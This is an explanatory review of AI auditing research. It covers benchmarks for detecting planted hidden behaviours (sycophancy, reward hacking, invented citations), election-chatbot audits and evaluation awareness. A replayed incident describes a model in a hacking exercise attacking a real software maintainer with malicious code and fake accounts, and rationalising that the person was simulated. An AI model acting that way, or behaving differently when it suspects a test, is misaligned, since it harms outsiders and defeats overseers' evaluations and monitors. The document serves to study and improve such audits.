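Knowing a model's planted behaviour is not enough to compare auditing tools fairly. Suppose an auditor with a white-box tool discovers that a model favours used cars, and an auditor without the tool does not. The tool may have detected something inside the model. But the first auditor may have asked better questions, and the model might have described its rule to anyone who asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and build a benchmark that controls for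 it by fixing in advance how truthfully each model explains itself.

### Pando: ten examples of a hidden rule

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model. Each copy answers yes or no about a case with ten labelled fields. The cases concern buying a car, choosing a film, or deciding whether a request violates an AI system's policy. Each copy learned its own randomly drawn decision tree, in which the result of one test determines the next. The simplest trees test one field ("yes if the year is 2010 or earlier") and the most complex test four. The study included only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new cases.

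A third of the models learned only the answers. Another third learned to add a true reason, and the rest learned to add a confident reason that cited only fields that did not affect the decision.

In each audit, GPT-5.1 received ten random cases with the audited model's answers and wrote down the rule that seemed to explain them. GPT-4.1 then used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 more cases, and the score was the share it predicted correctly. In most conditions, GPT-5.1 also received the output of one tool for the same ten cases. The researchers asked a model for its reasons by having it continue its answer after "yes, because" or "no, because".

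| Information besides the ten answers | Models without explanations | Models with faithful explanations | Models with misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance propagation (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
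| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

The logit lens translates the activations at each layer into the tokens they most resemble, and circuit tracing draws a graph of the internal features that led to the output. Each figure is an average over about 240 models, with a margin of error of about two points.

Asking the model worked best when its reasons were faithful. When they were misleading, asking did worse than using the ten answers alone and 5.6 points worse than RelP. An auditor of a real model usually doesn't know whether its reasons are faithful. RelP was about equally accurate either way, which may be more useful to her than its modest lead.

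A simple program without access to the weights came close to RelP. It drew 200,000 random decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten answers, and let them vote on each new case. It scored 77.1% on models without explanations, 76.3% on those with faithful ones and 78.5% on those with misleading ones. The program had the advantage of being designed for rules that were decision trees, but its results still suggest that GPT-5.1 did not extract all the information it could from the ten answers.

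This matters for a theorem that Zhong and colleagues prove about the most that a white-box tool can add. Let Y be the model's answer to a new case X, D the ten known answers, V the model's own explanations, and W the tool's output. For an ideal auditor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much W reveals about Y to someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanations already reveal the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can help. Even a little information can be useful. A value of 0.005 allows a gain of up to five points, though it is small compared with the 0.69 for the result of a fair coin toss.

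The theorem does not cover an auditor that uses the data imperfectly, as GPT-5.1 did. A tool could help such an auditor just by drawing attention to a pattern in the ten answers. Because every tool in Pando worked from the same ten cases, RelP's gains cannot have come from asking better questions, but they could have come from reading the answers better.

### Fewer examples and harder rules

RelP helped most when there were few examples. With three known answers instead of ten, it scored about ten points higher than the answers alone, both for models without explanations and for models with misleading ones. Many rules fit three examples, so a hint about which field matters eliminates most of them. The gap narrowed as the number of examples rose to 50.

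The next table shows how harder rules affected the models without explanations. The field score is an F1 score, which combines the share of named fields that were right with the share of right fields that were named.

| Fields tested | Accuracy, answers alone | Accuracy with RelP | Field score, answers alone | Field score with RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% | 92.5% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% | 75.5% | 90.2% |
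| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% | 34.0% | 56.7% |

On the hardest rules all the methods scored between about 57% and 61%, although RelP was still much better at identifying the fields. An auditor who knows the fields still has to work out the thresholds and the outcome of each path. A tree that tests four fields has 15 tests, whose thresholds can all differ, and 16 paths to an answer. If the paths are equally common, ten random cases cover fewer than eight of them on average. Even an auditor who knew all 15 tests would have to guess the outcomes of the uncovered paths and would predict only about 74% of new cases correctly. Letting the auditor choose the queries, which Pando does not allow, would probably help more here than a better tool.

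### Scores that track the decision

To find out why only gradient methods helped, Zhong and colleagues examined the tools' scores for five fields of the car prompts, such as brand and colour, across 80 models. The brand matters in only some of these models, so a useful tool should give it a high score only where the model's rule uses it. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores the field alone explained, how much more its value explained, and how much more was explained by whether the rule used the field.

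| Tool | Which field it is | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, unusual features first | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Sparse autoencoder, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

For fuel economy, one of the numerical fields, RelP's average score was 18.1 in models whose rule used the field and 3.4 in the others. The corresponding logit lens averages were −9.9 and −10.2 for fuel economy, and −0.9 and −1.7 for price. An auditor comparing the logit lens scores would have learned that price generally scores higher than fuel economy, but almost nothing about the model's rule.

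The sparse autoencoder's labels had a similar problem. One was "car brands and models", which describes every car prompt whether or not the brand affects the answer. In CHIVE, too, tools that read activations mostly described what was present rather than what caused the behaviour.

RelP's scores are still noisy. One model's only rule was to output "yes" for used cars. For one used car, RelP gave the car's condition the highest score, 7.85, but gave the price 6.82, although the price had no effect.

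Zhong and colleagues also had Claude Code, a programming agent, try to improve the audit. It tested 78 versions in about 25 hours, for about $600. The best version combined RelP with program-generated candidate rules and checks against all ten examples, which raised accuracy on the car models from 80.7% to 82.7%. More than 45 attempts failed, including ones that used sparse autoencoders and attention weights, and none found a new source of information. The agent could have missed something, but clumsy presentation probably doesn't fully explain the other tools' poor results.

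### A replication on retrained models

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) asked whether Pando's training had damaged the models. They took 80 of the car models that gave no explanations and retrained Gemma on the same rules with a gentler method. The original models had kept only 85.7% of Gemma's score for chat quality, and a judge could tell their reasoning on maths problems from Gemma's about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The retrained models were much closer to Gemma on both measures.

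Wang and colleagues then repeated Pando's procedure with nine methods on all 160 models. The logit lens tended to improve more on models whose general abilities had recovered more. In one example, the lens's accuracy rose from 56% to 76%. When the model rejected a BMW, its usual answer for that brand, the token "BMW" now appeared near the top of the readings. Changes in the plain gradient's accuracy showed no such relationship with recovery. Pando's results may therefore understate how well the logit lens works, while its result for gradients looks more robust.

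The replication also showed that repeated audits of the same model can give very different results. Audits using RelP found a one-field rule in all five runs on one model. On another model with a three-field rule, five runs never fully recovered the rule, and their accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Averages over hundreds of models hide this variation, but it matters to an auditor examining one model, who should repeat the analysis several times.

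Some of Pando's rules were simpler than intended. The answers at the ends of each tree were random, so both results of a test sometimes led to the same answer. Ten of the 20 rules meant to use two fields effectively used only one. Even for rules with four fields, the best single-field rule would have predicted about 70% of the answers, more than any of the tools did. Nobody could reliably pick that rule from ten examples, but the tools' lower scores show that they also missed good approximations.

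### AuditBench: looking for an unknown habit

In Pando, the auditor knows that the answer depends on some of ten listed fields. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a more open task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some models flatter every user, and others invent citations about AI safety or favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Four models share each behaviour, two that learned it from example conversations and two that learned it from documents describing it. Within each pair, one model resists admitting to the behaviour more strongly than the other.

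An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 chatted with each model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's planted behaviour. The audit succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

| Tools available | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
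| Having the model write user messages, many at once | 53.2% |
| Forcing the start of the reply, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In raw text completion, the model continues plain text without the usual markers of who is speaking. In the bulk versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the replies. These versions produced a large gain, while the non-bulk versions produced none.

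Sheshadri and colleagues class these techniques as black-box because the techniques work without access to the model's weights. However, they require control over the prompt format, which an ordinary chat service sets for the user, so an outside auditor of a public chatbot may be unable to use the tool that reached 58%.

The white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations as it generates text. Among models that resisted less, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those that had learned their behaviour from documents, but made little difference on those that had learned it from conversations. On models that resisted more, they lowered success by almost four points on average. No tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest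 group, the models that had learned from conversations and resisted more.

White-box tools sometimes greatly improved results on an individual model. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With each of two of the bulk prompting tools, it did so in 15.

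In another case, prompting helped but none of the white-box tools did. A model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When the agent had it write messages from the user's side, the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared the model's replies to researchers from different laboratories. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

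### Evidence that agents failed to use

Some tools revealed relevant evidence but did not improve the agents' success, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One reason is that agents neglected useful tools. When they could use text completion on only one prompt at a time, they did not use it at all in two thirds of the audits. Agents that could set the opening words of a reply often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.

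Misleading evidence also distracted agents from better ideas. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those faults. With Petri's transcripts, agents found a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. But they found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60, because they relied on the transcripts and explored less on their own.

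Even good evidence did not always lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder flagged a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew peppier as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

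A low success rate in AuditBench therefore does not prove that a tool's output is uninformative. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a more capable one might use the same output better. The gap is milder in Pando, where RelP raised the field score by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7 on models without explanations.

AuditBench's scoring is also lenient, because it doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model audited 32 medical prediction models using only their predictions. It found the planted flaws in 96% of runs, but many of the other problems it reported failed a check on the audited model. Such false alarms would take up much of an auditor's time on a real system, where nobody can tell her which findings are correct.

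### How both benchmarks can be right

White-box access helped in Pando, while black-box tools did best in AuditBench. These results are compatible because the white-box tools that helped in Pando were gradient attributions, which AuditBench did not test. Its white-box tools read or steer activations. The benchmarks largely agree on the tools they both tested. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little or no benefit in either, apart from single cases such as the model that opposed regulation.

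The tasks also favour different tools. Pando supplies ten prompts in which the planted rule is at work, and token attribution is designed to find which of their fields matter. In AuditBench, the hard part is finding a prompt that triggers the behaviour. If the agent never mentions Anthropic, the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers behaves normally, and scoring the words in the agent's prompts cannot reveal the missing word. Tools that generate many varied prompts are much better suited to this search.

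An auditor could use bulk prompting to find an odd reply, then attribution to suggest which words of the prompt to edit. Neither benchmark tests this combination.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes another way to avoid searching for triggers. In controlled tests, fine-tuning a limited set of a model's parameters on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours without the auditor knowing what triggers them. The auditor needs permission to train the model, and the method still needs to be compared with other auditing tools.

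### Training data in audits

Human teams have also competed to find a planted behaviour, in an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2025 in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. Their model had learned to exploit the supposed errors of reward models, the programs that score replies during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had been trained on text claiming that reward models give such recipes high scores. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams discovered the objective.

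The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The training data was valuable because it included documents describing the errors that the model had learned to exploit. The game does not show how much the data contributed by itself, because the teams that had it also had the weights. Four teams are also too few to estimate reliably how often each kind of access would lead to success.

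Neither Pando nor AuditBench tested influence functions, which are one way to search training data. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tests six existing methods, including influence functions, in three experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The planted training examples are harmful, contain a trigger for a hidden behaviour, or introduce contaminated knowledge. When the model shows the resulting behaviour, a good method should rank these examples at the top.

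This is easier than an audit in one respect, because the researchers already have an output that shows the behaviour. An auditor would have to find one before she could compute any document's influence on it.

Influence functions can fail such tests even when the calculation is accurate, because they usually measure behaviour by the loss. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, compare the loss with alternatives such as the margin, which is the logit of the answer minus the highest logit among the other answers. Suppose a model can deny an application, approve it or refer it to a person, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of denial is 67%. If a training example lowers the logit for referral to −2, the probability of denial rises to 72%, so the example is influential as measured by the loss. But the margin between denial and approval is still 1, so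 the example is irrelevant to why the model denied the application instead of approving it.

Li and colleagues show that such differences can change the whole ranking. In a simple classifier of clothing images, where they could compute the effects of a training step exactly, ranking by loss gave a substantially different order from ranking by margin. In their experiments on language models, measures that matched the behaviour of interest identified relevant training examples that the usual loss-based scores had obscured. Similarly, Sindlinger and colleagues found that the rankings for some grammatical patterns worked poorly unless they subtracted the score for the incorrect sentence.

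These results suggest that influence functions are more promising for answering a specific question ("why deny and not approve?") than a general one. They do not yet show that an investigator would uncover more hidden behaviours with influence scores than with keyword search.

### Realism of planted behaviour

Pando's setting is artificial. Its models are small, its prompts list every relevant fact, and its rules use at most four of ten fields. A real chatbot might respond to something that no single word expresses, such as a user's apparent level of education. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in such a simple setting are still informative, because a tool that fails there is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem.

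This argument assumes that planting makes a behaviour easier to find, which is not always true. Training damaged Pando's models, and this seems to have made the logit lens less effective. In AuditBench, faulty data trained some early models to invent the user's next message. Sheshadri and colleagues retrained these models and repeated the experiments.

Planting a behaviour can also make a tool look better than it is. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small models to each have one of three harmless habits: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing submarines into military topics. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same habit showed it about equally often. Even so, activation-reading tools found a habit much more easily with some training methods than with others.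 The ranking of the methods by ease of detection changed from one habit to another and sometimes between base models.

The most natural training method, mixing the habit into the model's ordinary post-training data, usually produced some of the hardest models to interpret. Models that learned a habit from another model's replies were also hard to interpret. Activation oracles identified the habit 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in those trained directly. The usual benchmarks, which add a habit in a separate round of training, may therefore exaggerate how well these tools would work on habits that arise naturally. Karvonen and colleagues also consider it unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over. The study of training methods did not test token attribution or influence functions, so it is unknown how much their results depend on the training method.

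Wang and colleagues tried to make the planted behaviour more realistic. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to show one of three biases when answering medical questions: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving low doses to Asian patients. An investigator agent audited 163 of these models. It was most successful with the racial bias and least successful with the age bias. White-box tools helped with the racial bias, but steering made the results worse for the age bias.

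Much of the variation came from how often models openly gave the patient's race, sex or age as a reason when they worked through a question. The more often a model did this, the better the agent did with questions alone (rank correlation 0.79). When a model states such reasons, reading its reasoning may be enough, leaving little for a white-box tool to add.

In the study by Szablewski and colleagues, the best results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of the same model before it learned the planted behaviour. Researchers who plant a behaviour always have that earlier model, but an auditor of a public chatbot usually has no comparable model.

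## Audits of models in public use

An auditor of a public chatbot has no list of planted faults to check her findings against, but on some subjects she can look up the right answers. Voting rules are a good example, because election offices publish them and a wrong answer can cause someone to lose their vote. The company running the chatbot also combines the model with a system prompt, usually some filters and often a search engine, and any of these can change an answer.

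### Voting questions before the 2026 midterms

Several groups tested chatbots on election questions before the US midterms of November 2026. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Both figures describe the same answers, so the failure rate depends heavily on what the tester counts as a failure.

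The rate also depends on which system the auditor tests. She can use the public website or the developer interface, which lets programmers send prompts to a model from their own software. The two may have different instructions, filters and search tools, so their answers may differ.

Finding out whether a chatbot's error rate differs between its developer interface and its website can take many questions. Suppose the true rates are 33% through the developer interface and 23% on the website. With 100 questions on each, an auditor would fail to find a statistically significant difference about two times in three. She would do better to put the same questions to both on the same day and examine those with different answers. She also has to decide whose experience she is measuring. The website's error rate matters to most voters, but the developer interface's rate matters to anyone who uses a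 help page that a newspaper or a county has built on it.

An audit from an earlier election year shows that results can depend on whether testers examine a model alone or the public website built around it. AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) assessed five models, including GPT-4 and Claude, through a software portal that the testers had built. OpenAI had pledged to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, but according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, none of the GPT-4 responses mentioned it. If OpenAI had put the referral on the ChatGPT website and not in the model, a test through a separate portal could not have shown it. Anthropic announced a pop-up for Claude's users only after the test had run, and a test of the model alone would have missed that too. A missing website feature does not excuse wrong answers, however,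 such as a GPT-4 response that incorrectly implied that people with felonies in Nevada would have to go through a process to regain their voting rights.

Some faults are omissions. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 responses from ChatGPT and Google AI and found them incomplete and inconsistent, although accuracy was improving. The two products directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time. Without that link, a voter may be unable to check even a correct answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) also looked for gaps between languages, which an English-only audit would miss.

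All these audits are broad and need only black-box access. They can show that a product gives wrong answers but rarely show why. A wrong registration deadline could come from old training data, an outdated web page that the search engine found, or the model misreading a correct page. An auditor could separate some of these causes by asking again with search turned off, or by pasting the correct page into the prompt.

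### Products that change during an audit

A company can change the model, the system prompt or the search engine without telling users. States United collected its responses over the autumn of 2025 and the following winter, long enough for a product to change more than once, so its averages may combine results from several versions.

An auditor can detect some changes by repeating a fixed set of questions at regular intervals. She should also record the date, the interface and any version number with every reply. Even then, she could not tell from a change in the replies which part of the product had changed.

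Undetected model updates can also create false evidence of bias. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 loan applications with one set of names on Monday and the same applications with other names on Friday. On Wednesday an update raises the denial rate from 20% to 25% for everyone. The auditor will find a gap of five percentage points in denial rates between the two sets of names, although the names had no effect. She can avoid this by sending the two versions of each application close together and in random order.

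Pairing also removes some of the effect of testing the wrong interface, because a fault that affects both versions equally cancels out. But an employer's hiring software might delete names before the model sees them, or add instructions that make the model give them more weight, and pairing doesn't correct for either. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant effect of names in five recent models, but their result applies to the prompts they wrote. A regulator who wants to know about a particular employer has to run the paired applications through that employer's software.

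### Replaying an incident

An audit can also begin with an incident. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the model's internet access on. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

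In this case, the system under test differed from the public one by design. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they can do. The 9 runs in 43 therefore do not indicate how often users of a public product would encounter such behaviour.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with altered prompts to find out why the model had attacked an outsider. A long task produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A second program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached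 the internet. In separate runs, they stopped the task and asked the model whether the attack would harm a real person and whether the exercise allowed it.

The researchers applied random combinations of 16 edits. Each edit added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet.

The edits changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more than half the time that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling the model not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

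Järviniemi and colleagues are right to find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 are at least as informative for explaining the behaviour. A direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks, whereas evidence that the target was real made no measurable difference. With 25 runs, the true attack rate under the prohibition could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers also note that such limits would normally appear in the system prompt or the user's instructions, where a model might give them more weight than in a summary of its own work.

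Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. With either question, an auditor would have formed a much better opinion of Mythos 5 by interviewing it about its limits than by watching it work.

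Reading the models' reasoning would have helped only partly. Depending on the model, it had considered possible harm in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack. A monitor that searched the reasoning for such concerns would have found nothing in the rest. When Mythos 5 discussed the maintainer, it often argued that he or she was part of the simulation. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers who use such assistants keep the same file, so it is not evidence for either conclusion.

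Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument and found that Mythos 5 used them more than any other model did. All of the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured completing the task. The evidence is suggestive, but the test could have missed invalid arguments for the opposite conclusion, because the maintainer was a real person and readers are less likely to notice a bad argument for a true conclusion. Repeating the questions with a simulated maintainer would show whether the model's errors still favoured the same conclusion.

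Such arguments are plausible but unfaithful explanations in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, and they can mislead software as well as people. After a similar incident of its own, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning seemed to justify it.

### Behaviour across 100 scenarios

Because a replay explains only one incident, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the behaviour was more common by running eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises in Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor. Each exercise had a permitted target and began with a summary of failed attempts to break into it. The researchers recorded whether the model then tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and how often its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

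| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that results were fabricated | Main reason given for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
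| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical barriers |

The last two models have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to fail, so it might behave differently if attacking were easier. The failure rate alone would not have shown this. The stated reasons are only rough evidence, since many transcripts contained a mix of reasons and the models may not have reported theirs faithfully.

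The rates for the Anthropic models fell from 60% to 1% or less after Mythos 5. This looks like a large improvement, but it could also be because the newer models are better at recognising the test.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may take actions it would avoid in reality, and the test will then overstate the danger. The test will understate the danger if the model behaves better than usual because it believes someone is testing its behavior. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model often suspected a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replay for that reason.

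The second suspicion, that a run is an alignment test (a test of whether the model acts as intended), complicates the comparison of Anthropic's models. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs while working, although it identified the purpose in 45% of cases when asked afterwards. The newer models raised it much more often, and models that did so generally refrained from attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much of the improvement comes from training and how much from awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

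More recent tests suggest that the problem is growing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

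A simple formula shows why this matters. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its failure rate in those runs, and r₀ its failure rate in the others. Then

failure rate in the test = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of test conversations and 5% of real ones. If it never fails when it suspects a test but fails 10% of the time otherwise, its failure rate will be 0.4% in the test and 9.5% in public use, about 24 times as high.

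Larger tests do not solve the problem. For a model that does not suspect tests, 1,000 independent runs without a failure would put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those runs, only the other 40 are certain to show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%. Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, because a model is probably less likely to suspect a test in mild, ordinary scenarios.

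These numbers show how large the error could be, but the actual error may be smaller. A model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, or may behave the same either way. In either case, r₁ equals r₀ and the test is accurate. The 96% figure doesn't measure the difference between r₁ and r₀.

It would also help to know how often the model suspects that it is in a simulation during ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models say they are in a simulation even when they are not. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person while treating that person as part of the exercise. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model correctly stated that its surroundings were simulated. This seems right, since a model that will do harm whenever it believes nobody is real could harm real people when that belief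 is wrong.

Hiding a test from a model is difficult. In April 2026, AISI described running an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. Replaying conversations from real users, as Williams and colleagues did at OpenAI, should give a model fewer clues, at least until it starts using tools whose results the tester has to invent.

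### Internal evidence in system cards

A model may recognise that it is being tested without stating this in its output, so developers have started to look for signs of recognition in its activations. They report the results in system cards, which describe a new model and the tests it went through. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

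In Anthropic's procedure, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states goes through each transcript of an automated audit. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 1 means the readings contain no sign of it. Scores from 2 to 5 mean the evidence is weak or the awareness is unconnected to anything the model did. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect it to a specific choice or action.

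| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things. AISI counted cases in which the model considered that it might be in an evaluation. Anthropic excluded transcripts in which the model seemed aware of a test but the awareness appeared to have no effect. The two organisations also used different scenarios.

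Anthropic's figure is closer to what an auditor needs, because it concerns the effect on behaviour, but it doesn't give the direction or size of that effect. The audit made the model look safer than it is if the model refused a harmful request partly because it suspected a test, and more dangerous if it took a reckless step because it believed that nothing was real. Both transcripts could score 6 or more. The main criticism from cheema is that the card contains little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in the safety results. In its constitution for Claude, which sets out how the company wants the model to behave, Anthropic asks for consistent behaviour whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. Measuring the difference would show how close the company has come to achieving this.

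The scores also depend on a judge's opinion that awareness of being tested shaped the model's choice. The activation-reading tools in the CHIVE experiments rarely identified causes. Anthropic's investigators may have better tools, but intervening is the safer way to establish a cause. A developer could run each scenario with and without the obvious signs of a test and compare the failure rates. With white-box access, it could also use steering to weaken the internal signal of awareness. Steering can disturb other behaviour, as the false confessions in AuditBench showed, so the developer would need to compare its effects with those of similarly strong steering in an unrelated direction.

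An outsider cannot repeat such measurements on a closed model and has to trust the developer's account. Explanations also need checking, because a provider can deliberately make them misleading.

### Where gradient methods could contribute

The election audits examined chatbots' replies, and AISI's replay also examined the models' full reasoning. None of them relied on influence functions or token attribution. Ruis and colleagues applied influence functions to two Cohere models, but to study how the models reason, not to investigate a failure in public use.

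Token attribution might have shortened the replay. The summary that Mythos 5 received contained many statements about its progress, its target and its remaining options. With access to the model's gradients, the researchers could have computed attribution scores for the decision to continue and used them to choose which statements to change first. They would still have had to change the statements and rerun the model, because attribution scores do not reliably predict the effect of a deletion.

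The replay did not establish how training contributed to the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks and that its training in good conduct carried over poorly to long, difficult work. They describe their evidence as indirect because they lack information about the training process. Influence functions could in principle show which training examples pushed the model towards the attack, but part of the cause may lie in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and receives scores for them. The standard influence formula assumes a fixed set of training examples, so an investigator would need a record of those attempts and scores and a method adapted to them. Anthropic could run a simpler check by training a version of the model with different rewards and putting it through the same replay.

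## What access auditors are given, in practice and in law

Only Anthropic could run most of the remaining checks on Mythos 5, because outsiders don't have the model's weights or training records. Researchers disagree about how much of this material an auditor needs.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only send queries cannot do a rigorous audit. There are far too many possible prompts to test, so she has to guess which ones matter, and her guesses bias the result. She also can't examine the parts of the product separately, so if a chatbot refuses a request, she can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. A developer who knows her test prompts can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations based on queries often misidentify what caused an output, and the reasons a language model gives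 for its answers tend not to match how it reached them.

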